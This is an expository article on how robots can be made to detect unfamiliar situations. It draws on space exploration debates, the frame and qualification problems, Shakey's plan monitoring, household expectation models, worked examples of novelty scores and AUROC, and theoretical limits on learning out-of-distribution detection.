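# Programming robots to recognise unforeseen situations

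## The claim that a robot cannot ask "what have we here?"

Novelty detection means making a machine recognise when something differs from what it has met before. It matters more for robots than for most computer programs because robots act on what they sense. A robot arm that mistakes a strange object for a familiar one may crush it or put it in the wrong place. Factory robots mostly avoid this problem because engineers arrange for the same parts to arrive in the same positions. Engineers cannot control homes, hospitals, roads or the surfaces of other planets in this way.

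Sceptics often claim that a robot can handle only the situations its makers foresaw, and that nobody knows how to program one to stop in front of something odd and ask "what have we here?" Roboticists treat much the same question as a research problem, as shown by the title of *How do you get a robot to recognize a surprise?*, from NASA's JPL, the laboratory that runs the Mars rovers. The World Economic Forum's *Robots still lack this basic human talent* (2017) illustrates the sceptical view with a washing machine that follows its rules and ruins the clothes when someone in a hurry picks the wrong programme.

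### Orange soil on the Moon

The best-documented form of the claim comes from the debate over whether to send people or robots into space. In *Launching the Right Stuff*, an essay for *Natural History* magazine, Neil deGrasse Tyson (2004) conceded that a robot usually costs about a fiftieth as much to send as a person, and that an astrophysicist who cared only about science per dollar would send robots. But he objected that a robot can only "look for what it has already been programmed to find", and so cannot fully take in unexpected discoveries. He makes the same argument in his book *Space Chronicles*.

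Tyson's example was Harrison Schmitt, the only geologist to have walked on the Moon, who noticed odd orange soil during the Apollo 17 mission of 1972 and immediately collected a sample. The colour came from tiny beads of volcanic glass. He wrote that a robot of 2004 could run elaborate chemical analyses and transmit detailed images but could not react to a surprise as Schmitt had. The essay compares one human success with a general statement about machines, and reports no trial in which a robot met something odd and failed to notice it.

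The Apollo Lunar Surface Journal, an annotated record of the landings, shows what the noticing involved. Schmitt had stirred up the soil with his feet near a boulder. Earlier he had seen spots of colour on the ground that proved to be sunlight reflected off the gold foil on the astronauts' vehicle, so he checked for reflections before accepting that this colour was real. His companion, Eugene Cernan, raised his visor to check too. Then Schmitt dug a trench across the patch, and Houston asked for a core sample, all during a 34-minute stop. Explaining the colour took longer. Time's *Apollo 17* reported that some scientists first suspected rust, which would have pointed to water or oxygen escaping from volcanic vents.

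Chad Orzel (2012), in *Exploring Space*, answered the version in the book and called the argument "too generous to humans, and too hard on the robots". Mars rovers send pictures to Earth, where geologists choose what to examine by much the same signs that Schmitt noticed, such as an unusual shape or a change of colour. Scientists found the "blueberries", small spheres of the iron mineral hematite, this way in pictures from the Opportunity rover. In 2006 a wheel locked on its twin, Spirit. The drivers on Earth began steering the rover backwards, and the dragging wheel exposed a layer of silica under the dust. Orzel also pointed to psychology experiments in which people overlook a gorilla right in front of them, and a geologist with limited time on Mars might well overlook a rock.

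This is a strong argument about whether to send astronauts, but it barely affects the claim about machines, because people did the noticing in both Mars cases. A rover without them would have driven over the blueberries. Relying on people also requires time to wait for their response. A signal takes about half an hour to reach Mars and return, which is tolerable when a robot is studying a rock but too slow when a glass is slipping out of its gripper.

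Orzel's point about human lapses is a stronger objection to Tyson, since it makes ordinary human performance the standard for a robot. One such lapse occurred later in the Apollo 17 mission, when someone in Houston, watching through the remote-controlled television camera, spotted what looked like a patch of orange on a distant mountainside. The camera operator zoomed in, and mission control began to question the astronauts before realising that the patch was an out-of-focus orange pennant, fixed to an explosive charge about ten metres from the vehicle.

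### Whether noticing requires a list

Alex Ellery had made a more technical case in *A Robotics Perspective on Human Spaceflight* in 2001. Robot software at the time relied largely on rules such as "if this condition holds, take that action". These rules work only in the domain they were written for, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Engineers would need to know a planet well to write good rules for a rover, but rovers are sent because that knowledge is lacking. Ellery concluded that nobody can predict every event and every kind of failure.

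The premise about prediction is hard to dispute, and it is related to the frame problem, the old puzzle of how a reasoner can tell which facts bear on its situation without checking them all. The conclusion about robots needs a further premise, that a machine can notice only what somebody has put on a list. Kiri Wagstaff, a data scientist at JPL, rejected that premise in the laboratory's article. She proposed giving the robot a "model of normality", a description of what it should expect to see, so that it can detect anything sufficiently different. Engineers then need to describe only the familiar, of which they have plenty of examples. In a new environment, the spacecraft would build the model from its own observations. Researchers have since tried the idea on images from Mars and much else.

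Even people sympathetic to robots have doubted that the machines will soon match a person in the field. Physics World's *Human versus machine, in space* (2022) reports a 2021 estimate by the astrobiologist Chris McKay that robotic capability would have to double at least five times to equal that of a capable human field assistant. He estimated that each doubling would take more than a decade, though he thought innovation might greatly shorten the wait. The estimate covers everything a field assistant does, and noticing oddities is a small part of the job.

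### Four abilities in one question

The question "What have we here?" covers several things that happened at the crater. Schmitt noticed that the soil was unusual. Scientists characterised it, first wrongly as rust and then correctly as glass. The crew and Houston judged it important enough to spend scarce minutes on, and they responded by digging a trench and taking a core sample.

A machine can have some of these abilities without the others. Inside Science described a "cyborg astrobiologist", software that picks out unusual patches in pictures of terrain without prior training on such pictures. It cannot identify lichen or coal, so a person has to look at whatever it flags. AEGIS, a program on the Curiosity rover, chooses targets for the rover's laser without waiting for instructions from Earth, but the targets must meet criteria set by the science team, which is close to what Tyson said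 robots do.

Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, proposed building the abilities as separate modules, and illustrated them with a robot that greets hotel guests. When the robot sees an unfamiliar face, it has to work out whether the newcomer is a person or a dog, and whether a person is a guest or someone making a delivery, using clues such as luggage. It should ignore a new piece of furniture, which is just as unfamiliar but irrelevant to its task. If the newcomer is a guest, the robot asks for a name, takes some pictures and learns the face. If it is a dog, the robot calls a hotel employee.

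Liu and colleagues accept that characterising something new takes a great deal of prior knowledge about the world. But they argue that the sceptical view overlooks how few useful responses most applications have, even though the possible surprises may be unlimited. A car, for example, can slow down, stop or swerve. Designers can therefore start with the responses and consider only the features of a strange object that would decide between them. When the machine cannot tell which response is right, it can take a low-risk default. The argument is plausible, but they offer little evidence for it, because the system they built is a text chatbot that learns new phrasings of commands.

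### A mug and a hearing aid

Suppose a robot arm loads the dishwasher in a family kitchen. Its makers trained it on many thousands of plates, forks, glasses and mugs, but no turquoise mugs. One evening it comes across a turquoise mug, which is new but harmless, so the robot should load it like any other. It then comes across a plain white mug of a kind it has handled many times, with a hearing aid lying in the bottom. This situation is also new, but a hot wash would probably destroy the hearing aid, so the robot should leave the mug on the counter and tell someone.

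A robot that never stopped for unfamiliar objects would handle the turquoise mug correctly but would also wash the hearing aid. Stopping for every unfamiliar object would protect the hearing aid, but the robot would also stop for the mug, the new sieve and the visitor's lunchbox, and the family would eventually switch it off.

The claim that nobody can program the right behaviour means different things depending on how the robot got its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. In a hand-written program, engineers write the policy themselves, for example "if the object matches the description of a mug, grasp it by the handle and place it on the upper rack". Here the claim means that programmers cannot write a rule for a hearing aid if they never thought of one. That is literally true, but a program can end with a catch-all rule to stop if nothing matches. Sojourner, the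 small rover that landed on Mars in 1997, had a similar rule, which made it stop and wait whenever it tilted or its wheels slipped, whatever the cause. According to Ellery, the rule caused extensive trouble among the rocks, and the rover averaged about a metre a day. A catch-all would have a worse defect in the kitchen, where it would never be triggered because the white mug matches the description of a mug.

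Hand-written logic can go further than a catch-all. Scilog's *Artificial intelligence plus common sense* describes a project in Graz in which researchers gave a robot a formal language for its actions and beliefs, so that it could work out that it had arrived on the fifth floor instead of the third and correct its beliefs. No one had to list that mishap in advance, but the robot did need a description of its world that included floors.

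Engineers create a learned policy by writing a training procedure and supplying examples, rather than by writing the policy line by line. The procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Such a policy may well load a turquoise mug correctly even if nobody foresaw a turquoise one, and to that extent the claim that robots handle only what their makers foresaw is false. However, the network produces some output for every input, and ordinary training does not require it to signal that an input is strange.

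In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model planned a robot's tasks by proposing skills such as "pick up the box", and learned functions estimated how well each would turn out. Sometimes the language model proposed picking up the table. That action was absent from the functions' training data, and some of their estimates for it were wrongly high, so the robot selected an impossible action. For learned policies, then, the sceptical claim is that no training method or added component will reliably signal that a situation is unfamiliar. Such a component is usually a runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) that a robot must always choose some action, even if that is standing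 still, so the monitor needs a fallback, which is what the robot does after an alarm.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Researchers describe familiarity in terms of distributions. A distribution is a statistical source, such as the kitchens, lighting and crockery from which the training pictures came, each with its own frequency. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (2025) uses the term for robot inputs that fall outside the training distribution. However, Sinha and colleagues note that the field has no agreed, precise account of what makes data OOD. It is also hard to tell from a single mug which source it came from. Being OOD is different from being likely to cause a failure, because a policy can also fail on an in-distribution object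 that was rare in training, such as a mug lying upside down behind a pan.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two main ways in which the source can change. In a covariate shift, familiar things look or sound different but are still the same kinds of thing. The paper's example is a vision system that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. If *x* is the camera image and *y* is the correct label, a covariate shift changes p(*x*), how often each kind of image turns up, but not p(*y* | *x*), the correct label for a given image. The turquoise mug is an example. In a semantic shift the labels themselves change, most simply because a kind of thing turns up that was not in the training data. The hearing aid is an example if the training data contained no hearing aids.

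If the robot can already recognise hearing aids, perhaps from tidying bedside tables, only the object's location is unusual. Liu and colleagues call this contextual novelty and give the example of a deer in a crowded city street. A detector that examines each object separately will not flag the hearing aid or the deer.

The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2025) list anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and outlier detection as closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and note that newer models have further blurred the boundaries between them.

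### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors reduce the question to one number, the novelty score, which is higher when an input seems less familiar. In the definition that Liu and colleagues give, the detector measures how far the input lies from each known class and keeps the smallest result:

novelty(*x*) = min { distance(*x*, class 1), …, distance(*x*, class *k*) }

Suppose a crude detector measures only an object's width and scores the object by its distance from the nearest known category, counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. It raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold, here 3. Mugs in training averaged 8 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and teaspoons averaged 3 cm with a standard deviation of 0.25 cm. A turquoise mug 8.2 cm wide is 0.4 standard deviations from the mug average, so it scores 0.4. A hearing aid 2.5 cm wide is 11 standard deviations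 from the mug average but only 2 from the teaspoon average, so it scores 2. Both scores are below the threshold, so the detector raises no alarm and the robot washes the hearing aid as a teaspoon. A detector that measured colour would have stopped for the mug, so the result depends heavily on which features the score includes.

In the case of the robot and the table, the researchers trained several copies of each learned function and used the disagreement between copies as the score. Disagreement was about ten times larger on impossible actions than on familiar ones, so they could set thresholds in between, at 0.10 for picking, 0.12 for placing and 0.06 for pushing. They had a set of impossible actions to calibrate with, but there is no such set for surprises that nobody has thought of.

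Two rates describe how a threshold performs. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases that the detector wrongly flags, and the detection rate is the share of truly novel or failing cases that it flags. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers specify a maximum false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. Even at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a kitchen robot that handles 60 ordinary items a day will stop needlessly about 219 times a year, and it may stop only once for a truly novel item, such as a hearing aid.

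Here are six items with invented scores from a better detector:

| Item | Status | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| White plate | Familiar | 0.1 |
| Steel fork | Familiar | 0.3 |
| Wet glass with glare | Familiar | 0.6 |
| White mug with hearing aid | Novel | 0.4 |
| Wooden toy | Novel | 0.7 |
| Turquoise mug | Novel | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the glass, the toy and the turquoise mug. Its false alarm rate is one in three and its detection rate is two in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also catches the hearing aid without adding false alarms. Raising it to 0.65 removes the false alarm, but the detector still misses the hearing aid.

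Because results depend on the threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen novel item higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Three novel and three familiar items make nine pairs. The turquoise mug and the toy each score higher than all three familiar items, and the hearing aid scores higher than the plate and the fork but not the glass. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore correctly ranked, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

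Detectors on real machines can reach higher figures. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) reports 0.96 for a mobile robot and up to 0.98 for an autonomous vessel. Such figures depend on which novel cases the testers chose. If the hearing aid had been the only novel item in the table, the same detector would have scored 2/3. AUROC also counts every novel case equally, although some misses are much more serious than others. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, for which failing to see a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed matters much less than failing to see a nearby tree.

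## Why surprises cannot be listed in advance

Ellery's premise, that nobody can predict everything that might happen to a robot, is older than the Mars rovers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had the same difficulty trying to give a computer common sense. He wanted a program to store its knowledge as sentences of logic and to choose actions by proving that it should perform them. Such a program needs a rule stating when each action works. *Circumscription*, which McCarthy published in 1980, uses the example of a rowboat to show why nobody can finish writing such a rule.

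### The rowboat

A rowboat will get someone across a river if the oars and rowlocks are there, are unbroken and fit each other, and if the boat does not leak. Anyone can think of another condition, but each one added to a program's rule makes the rule harder to apply, because the program has to prove that the condition holds before it can act. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

McCarthy illustrated this problem with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagined a dunce who suggests walking to a bridge upstream. If you rule out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When you tell him the solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. He is logically right each time, because the puzzle's wording doesn't exclude any of these things.

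McCarthy's way out was to write the rule as "a boat can cross unless something prevents it", and then to assume that nothing prevents it except what follows from the known facts. He called this assumption circumscription, and expressed it as a formula:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → P(*x*))] → ∀*x* (P(*x*) → Φ(*x*))

A(P) stands for the known facts about a property P, such as "prevents the crossing". Φ is any property that fits the same facts and applies only to things that have P. Under the formula, everything with P must also have Φ, so P applies to nothing beyond what the facts require. If the program is given only the facts that A, B and C are blocks, it concludes that there are no other blocks. It withdraws that conclusion when given the fact that D is a block, whereas in ordinary logic an extra premise never removes a conclusion.

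A dishwasher program could use the rule "a mug can go in the rack unless something prevents it". If its facts cover only cracks and gold rims, it will assume that a plain, uncracked mug is safe to wash. The rule lets the robot act without a complete list of exceptions, but the robot will also wash a mug with a hearing aid in it. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is only as good as the facts behind it. He wrote that one can rely on it in a river-crossing puzzle, but that it is a conjecture on a real river bank, where a cautious program might look for more facts before acting.

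He also rejected the suggestion that the program should just treat bridges and sea monsters as improbable. People settle on the normal reading before they have thought of a sea monster, so they have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This objection only partly applies to a novelty score, because it needs no list of alternatives.

### Side effects and Dennett's robots

While the qualification problem concerns what must be true before an action, the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what is true afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with a program that has one rule for painting things and another for moving them. Someone paints a red object blue and moves it from the house to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because it has no rule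 that moving things leaves their colour unchanged. Programmers can add rules for what each action leaves unchanged, but *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* of them, which is nearly 10,000 rules for 50 actions and 200 properties.

Logicians replaced these rules with the default assumption that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. According to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is more or less solved. The remaining question is which facts a robot should reconsider after it acts. If it takes a cup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too, even though the task did not involve spoons. Likewise, if a robot puts a mug in the dishwasher, a hearing aid left in the mug goes in with it.

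The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels* opens with a story about this problem. A robot called R1 has a spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it. R1's stored facts included that the bomb was on the wagon, but it had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb too. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb explodes when R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

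These robots failed to judge what mattered. None of them met anything unfamiliar, so a perfect novelty detector would not have saved R1. Dennett argued that better knowledge would not have been enough either. Even if R1D1 had known the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb would stay on the wagon, it would still have had to pick that fact out from all the others in time to use it.

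### Dreyfus on relevance

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that writing rules to specify what is relevant cannot work. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people experience objects as already connected and meaningful, whereas artificial intelligence researchers assumed that a mind starts with isolated facts and adds their significance later.

*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) describes the difficulty as a regress. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had proposed giving programs "frames", descriptions of typical situations such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. But a program must recognise a party before it can use the party frame. To recognise one, it must know which facts matter for recognising parties, which requires another frame, and so on. Similarly, a frame for clearing up after dinner might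 treat anything in a mug as leftovers. If the mug contains a hearing aid, the program needs a different frame and a reason to switch to it.

Dennett's doubts about frames were more practical. He accepted that such programs perform well while the world fits their stereotypes, but noted that they typically cannot recover when it does not. Though a designer can patch each failure afterwards, Dennett expected a program to go on behaving like an insect stuck in a routine until it could learn from its errors without the designer.

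One reply to Dreyfus is that people also fail to foresee the consequences of what they do, so a program could consider a limited number of facts and accept some mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this reply does not specify where to draw the limit. Fodor is right, but an engineer does not need a general theory of relevance to build a kitchen robot. A limit that works in nearly all kitchens would be enough, and we cannot use the regress argument to determine how often a particular limit will fail. Dreyfus's conclusion was also narrower than the popular claim about robots. He was arguing against digital computers that follow rules, and he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body from components sufficiently like those of a human being.

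### Checking a plan on Shakey

Dennett wanted a robot making a midnight snack to be surprised if the mayonnaise turned out to be concrete or someone had glued the beer glass to the shelf. He observed that "to be surprised you have to have expected something else". Wagstaff's model of normality is based on the same idea. If a program expects the knife to sink into the mayonnaise, a single check can detect concrete, ice or a closed lid.

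Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes, had software of this kind by 1971. The Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson, 1984, *Shakey the Robot*). A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans. For each action, STRIPS listed the preconditions, the statements that the action makes true and the statements that it removes. A second program, PLANEX, supervised the plan while the robot carried it out.

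PLANEX worked out what had to be true at each point for the rest of the plan to succeed. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, called each such set of statements a kernel. The last kernel contains the statements that prove the task complete. Each earlier kernel contains the preconditions of the next action, plus whatever the following kernel requires that this action will not itself bring about. For a plan to grasp a mug and place it in a rack, the kernels would be:

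| Point in the plan | What must be true | What the robot does if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| After placing | The mug is in the rack | Stops, because the task is complete |
| Before placing | The gripper holds the mug, and a slot is free | Places the mug |
| Before grasping | The mug is on the counter, the gripper is empty, and a slot is free | Grasps the mug |

After every action, PLANEX tests the kernels again, starting from the end of the plan. If the mug slips back onto the counter, the kernel before grasping is true again, so the robot picks the mug up a second time. If someone else has put the mug in the rack, the robot skips the remaining steps. If someone has filled the last slot, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

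Fikes traced how Shakey should push three boxes together when its map contained three errors. On the way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box missing from the map. It backs off, photographs the obstacle, adds it to the map and sets out again. The first box is not where the map shows it, so the robot takes another picture and corrects the map. The box is already next to the second one, so PLANEX drops the step of pushing them together. Then the robot finds a closed door that the map shows as open, so STRIPS plans a route through two other doors.

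This scenario was worked out on paper, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) reported that PLANEX was by then helping to control the real robot. They noted that making a whole new plan after every step would avoid many execution problems but use too many resources.

PLANEX checks only the statements that STRIPS used to prove that the plan would work, and treats everything else as irrelevant. This keeps the checks short, but it would not have saved R1. A plan to get a battery out of a room does not mention the bomb, so PLANEX would report success even with the bomb ticking beside the robot. Dennett traced R1's mistake to the assumption behind STRIPS that an action changes only what its description lists.

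### Expectations about a household

A robot can also hold expectations that do not come from its current plan. *An Expectations Framework for Domestic Robot Assistants* (Karg and Kirsch, 2012) describes expectations about a home, each of which returns a normality value between 0 and 1. "The cup is on the table" returns 1 if true and 0 if false. An expectation that a person will stand at a cupboard for about four seconds returns a lower value the longer the person stays past that time. An expectation about where the person will go next returns the probability the program had assigned to the place the person actually went. The program averages the values, and when the average is low, it can look up which expectations failed.

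In a simulated kitchen, a robot had 15 expectations: that each of seven breakfast items would stay still, that each would stay off the floor, and that the table would not move. As the robot drove away, it knocked the table and some items fell. The average dropped to about 0.7, then dropped further when the robot turned round and detected more items on the floor. None of the expectations was about collisions. Karg and Kirsch point out that with the same 15 expectations, the robot would also detect the effects of an earthquake or of a child throwing things.

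They also tried the method in a real kitchen with a motion-tracking camera, using expectations about where a person would go next and how long they would stay there. One man acted out his routine from 14 weekday mornings, and his average score for each morning was between 0.75 and 0.84. Nine other people, who cleaned the kitchen instead, had average scores between 0.40 and 0.71. A threshold of 0.73 would have separated the man's 14 recordings from the other nine. The comparison changes both the activity and the person, but the score also fell in a recording in which the man began his routine and then stayed sitting at the table.

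Averaging can hide a serious problem. Suppose a robot has 15 equally weighted expectations, one of which is that there is no smoke. If the kitchen fills with smoke and nothing else is wrong, the average is 14/15, or about 0.93, which is higher than on any of the 14 mornings. Karg and Kirsch suggest watching critical values separately. Ordinary events can also score badly. If the program gives the refrigerator and the oven a probability of 0.4 each, it returns only 0.4 when the person goes to either one. Karg and Kirsch wrote some of their robot's expectations by hand and left open where a robot should get them.

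After detecting a violation, a robot still has to find what caused it. In *Unexpected Situations in Service Robot Environment*, Küstenmacher, Akhtar and colleagues studied cases in which every part of a household robot works but the task still fails. They group the causes into disturbances, imperfect perception, inadequate planning and problems in chaining actions together. Their program stores the physical properties of objects and applies rough, everyday versions of physical laws to work out what could have gone wrong. For example, if a cup is missing from the table after the robot lets go of it, the program could apply the rule that unsupported things fall and infer that the cup may have fallen to the floor. The method can explain an accident that nobody described beforehand, as long as it involves properties the programmers included.

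### A short list for the dishwasher

The engineers of the dishwasher robot might begin with five expectations:

| Expectation | Surprises that violate it |
|---|---|
| The fingers meet resistance when the gripper closes | The mug has gone, or the camera picked up a reflection |
| A mug weighs between 250 and 450 grams | Someone left coffee in the mug, or it is a plastic toy |
| The mug stays still in the gripper | The handle is greasy, or a person is pulling on the mug |
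| Nothing on the counter moves unless the robot touches it | A cat jumps up, or there is an earthquake |
| Loading an item takes less than 20 seconds | The rack has jammed, or a motor is failing |

The engineers did not need to think of the cat or the toy to write this list. The turquoise mug violates nothing, so the robot correctly loads it. But a mug with the hearing aid inside also passes, because the hearing aid adds only a few grams and a 350-gram mug stays well within the permitted weight range. Narrowing the range to a few grams would make the robot stop for nearly every mug. A mug that a child has decorated with water-soluble paint also passes, because none of the expectations concern paint.

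Adding more checks that depend only on the same variables, such as weight, movement and time, would not help. If a harmless situation and a dangerous one have the same values for all of these variables, every check gives the same result in both, so the robot either misses the danger or stops in the harmless situation too.

Adding a new variable would help, such as whether a mug looks empty from above. This check would catch the hearing aid, as well as a ring or a battery. Somebody still has to realise that the contents of a mug matter, but this is far easier than foreseeing a hearing aid. The check would also stop the robot for every teaspoon and tea bag. The engineers could add exceptions for those, but they would then be writing a list again, which brings back the qualification problem.

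### Reacting without knowing what has happened

*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why no list of surprises will ever be complete. People will invent new objects after the robot has left the factory. Developers skip unlikely events to save time and money. Customers will use the robot in places that the developers do not know. Familiar conditions combine in too many ways to test, since even 30 yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations. Finally, attackers will look for situations that the developers overlooked.

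Marron and colleagues recommend writing some of the robot's reactions in general terms, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Separate definitions then specify what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for a particular machine. A car on a motorway might reduce its speed, while a delivery vehicle in a factory might stop at once. They also recommend that a robot investigate. If a large unknown object blocks the delivery vehicle's path, the vehicle could prod it gently to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. The dishwasher robot could tilt a mug and watch whether anything slides out. They also suggest that a robot notice when an action has already failed, copy what others are doing and ask for help. As an example of copying, they cite the 2011 tsunami in Japan, when some drivers probably turned round only because the cars ahead had.

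Marron and colleagues drew these proposals from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a workshop for students, and did not test them on a robot. The rule about slowing down also works only if the program can detect when it does not understand a situation. The researchers define an object as unexpected if the system has no category for it, or has one but cannot match the object to it at the time. This definition covers a hearing aid that the robot has picked out as a separate object but, like the catch-all rule, does not help if the robot detects only a mug. They also suggest letting a system record an object's properties even when no category fits. The robot could then store "small, curved, plastic, in a mug" and ask a person about the object.

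### Whether the argument applies to learned policies

The argument succeeds against a certain kind of hand-written program. No finite list of preconditions covers every way an action can go wrong, and no set of checks can respond to a variable it does not use. But a program can notice surprises that are not on a list, as PLANEX could in 1971.

A learned policy has no list of preconditions to complete. It receives the whole camera image, so a visible hearing aid changes its input even if nobody thought of hearing aids. The regress of frames does not apply directly, because a neural network can respond without first looking up a description of the situation. Dreyfus's account of skill resembles training in one respect, since he described a learner who comes to distinguish situations more and more finely. He criticised the robots Rodney Brooks built at MIT for reacting only to fixed features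 of their surroundings and not learning.

The limit on variables still applies. If the camera is too low to see into the mug, the image is the same with and without the hearing aid, so training on such images cannot help. Even when the hearing aid is visible, the network may not respond to it. If every mug in the training data was safe to load, disregarding the contents never led to an error, so nothing in training made the network's output depend on them. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can act in ways sensitive to what is relevant in its context. On that definition, the problem applies to learned policies too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites philosophers who have argued that it arises for neural networks. How often a network misses something relevant has to be measured by experiment, but there are also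 theorems about what a detector can learn from familiar examples alone.

The expectations can also come from learning. A model trained on video can predict what the camera will show next, and a language model may indicate that hearing aids do not belong in a dishwasher, even if no engineer has considered what people leave in mugs. But engineers have to find a trained network's blind spots by testing, because it has no list of expectations they can read. With the five expectations above, they can see by reading that none mentions paint.

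## Mathematical results on recognising unfamiliar data

There are several discouraging mathematical results about whether a program can learn to recognise surprises from ordinary examples alone. However, these results depend on how familiar and novel inputs differ, and some of the worst cases are unlikely to arise in a kitchen.

### What a detector has to learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, state the task as follows. A program receives examples from a distribution D_in, such as pictures of mugs that are safe to wash. From these it must produce a rule, *h*, that labels any later input as familiar or novel. Most later inputs also come from D_in, but some come from a second distribution, D_out, and the program has no examples of those. The rule's risk is its error rate, weighted between the two sources:

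R(*h*) = (1 − α) R_in(*h*) + α R_out(*h*)

R_in is the false alarm rate, R_out is the share of novel inputs that the rule misses, and α is the weight on novel inputs, for example the share of all inputs that are novel. If α is 0.1, a rule that wrongly flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs and misses 40 per cent of novel ones has a risk of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.085. A rule that flags nothing has a risk of 0.1.

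Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some training algorithm, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest risk any available rule could achieve. The algorithm must do this for every pair of distributions under consideration, because the robot's makers do not know which distribution of unfamiliar data, D_out, the robot will meet.

If every pair of familiar and unfamiliar data distributions is possible, detection is not learnable. The difficulty comes from inputs that both distributions can produce, such as a picture from a camera too low to see into the mug. Flagging the picture causes false alarms, and accepting it causes misses. The better choice depends on how often people leave hearing aids in mugs, which a robot can't learn from pictures of safe mugs.

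Fang and colleagues then considered distributions that never produce the same input. They showed that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, detection is still not learnable with many common families of rules, including those that ordinary neural networks can represent. These families have a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many inputs they can label in every possible combination. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a program can learn to sort inputs into classes, but only when it has examples of every class. Fang and colleagues also proved similar results for AUROC.

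If the number of possible inputs is finite, a program could memorise every familiar one and flag the rest. Digital pictures are finite in number, but there are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale pictures of just 100 × 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels, and no robot could collect all the familiar ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

### How far apart familiar and novel inputs must be

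Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger negative result. No learner can guarantee a low risk, even when familiar and novel inputs never coincide and the learner can keep collecting examples until it chooses to stop.

Suppose a robot measures only the width of each object. In one kitchen, ordinary mugs come in every width from 7 to 9 cm. In another, they come in all the same widths except those in a tiny interval around 8.2137 cm, and the one novel object is exactly 8.2137 cm wide. However many mugs the robot measures, there will be tiny intervals in which it has seen none, so it cannot tell which kitchen it is in.

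Let *q* be the chance that the robot's rule accepts a given width. If that width belongs to the novel object, the risk from misses is α*q*. If all widths are ordinary, the risk from false alarms is (1 − α)(1 − *q*). Raising *q* increases the first risk and reduces the second, and they are equal when *q* is 1 − α. Both are then α(1 − α), so no learner can guarantee a lower risk in every kitchen. With α at 0.1, the limit is 0.09, only slightly below the 0.1 risk of never raising an alarm.

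The result changes if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The program can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, because none lies that close to a familiar one. At first it wrongly flags familiar inputs that are farther than τ from every training example, but these errors become rarer as examples accumulate.

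If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known width R, Garov and Chaudhuri can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They divide the region into small cubes and make sure that the program will probably have an example from every cube that contains a substantial share of the familiar inputs. With *d* measurements per input, there are at most M = (2√*d* × R/τ)^*d* cubes. To keep false alarms below a rate ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to have

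N = (M/ε) × ln(M/δ)

examples. Suppose the region is ten times as wide as the gap, and ε and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives about 2,400 examples for one measurement, 155,000 for two and 9 × 10²⁰ for ten. Fewer may do in practice, but the numbers show why the guarantee is of little use for raw camera pictures, which contain thousands of measurements.

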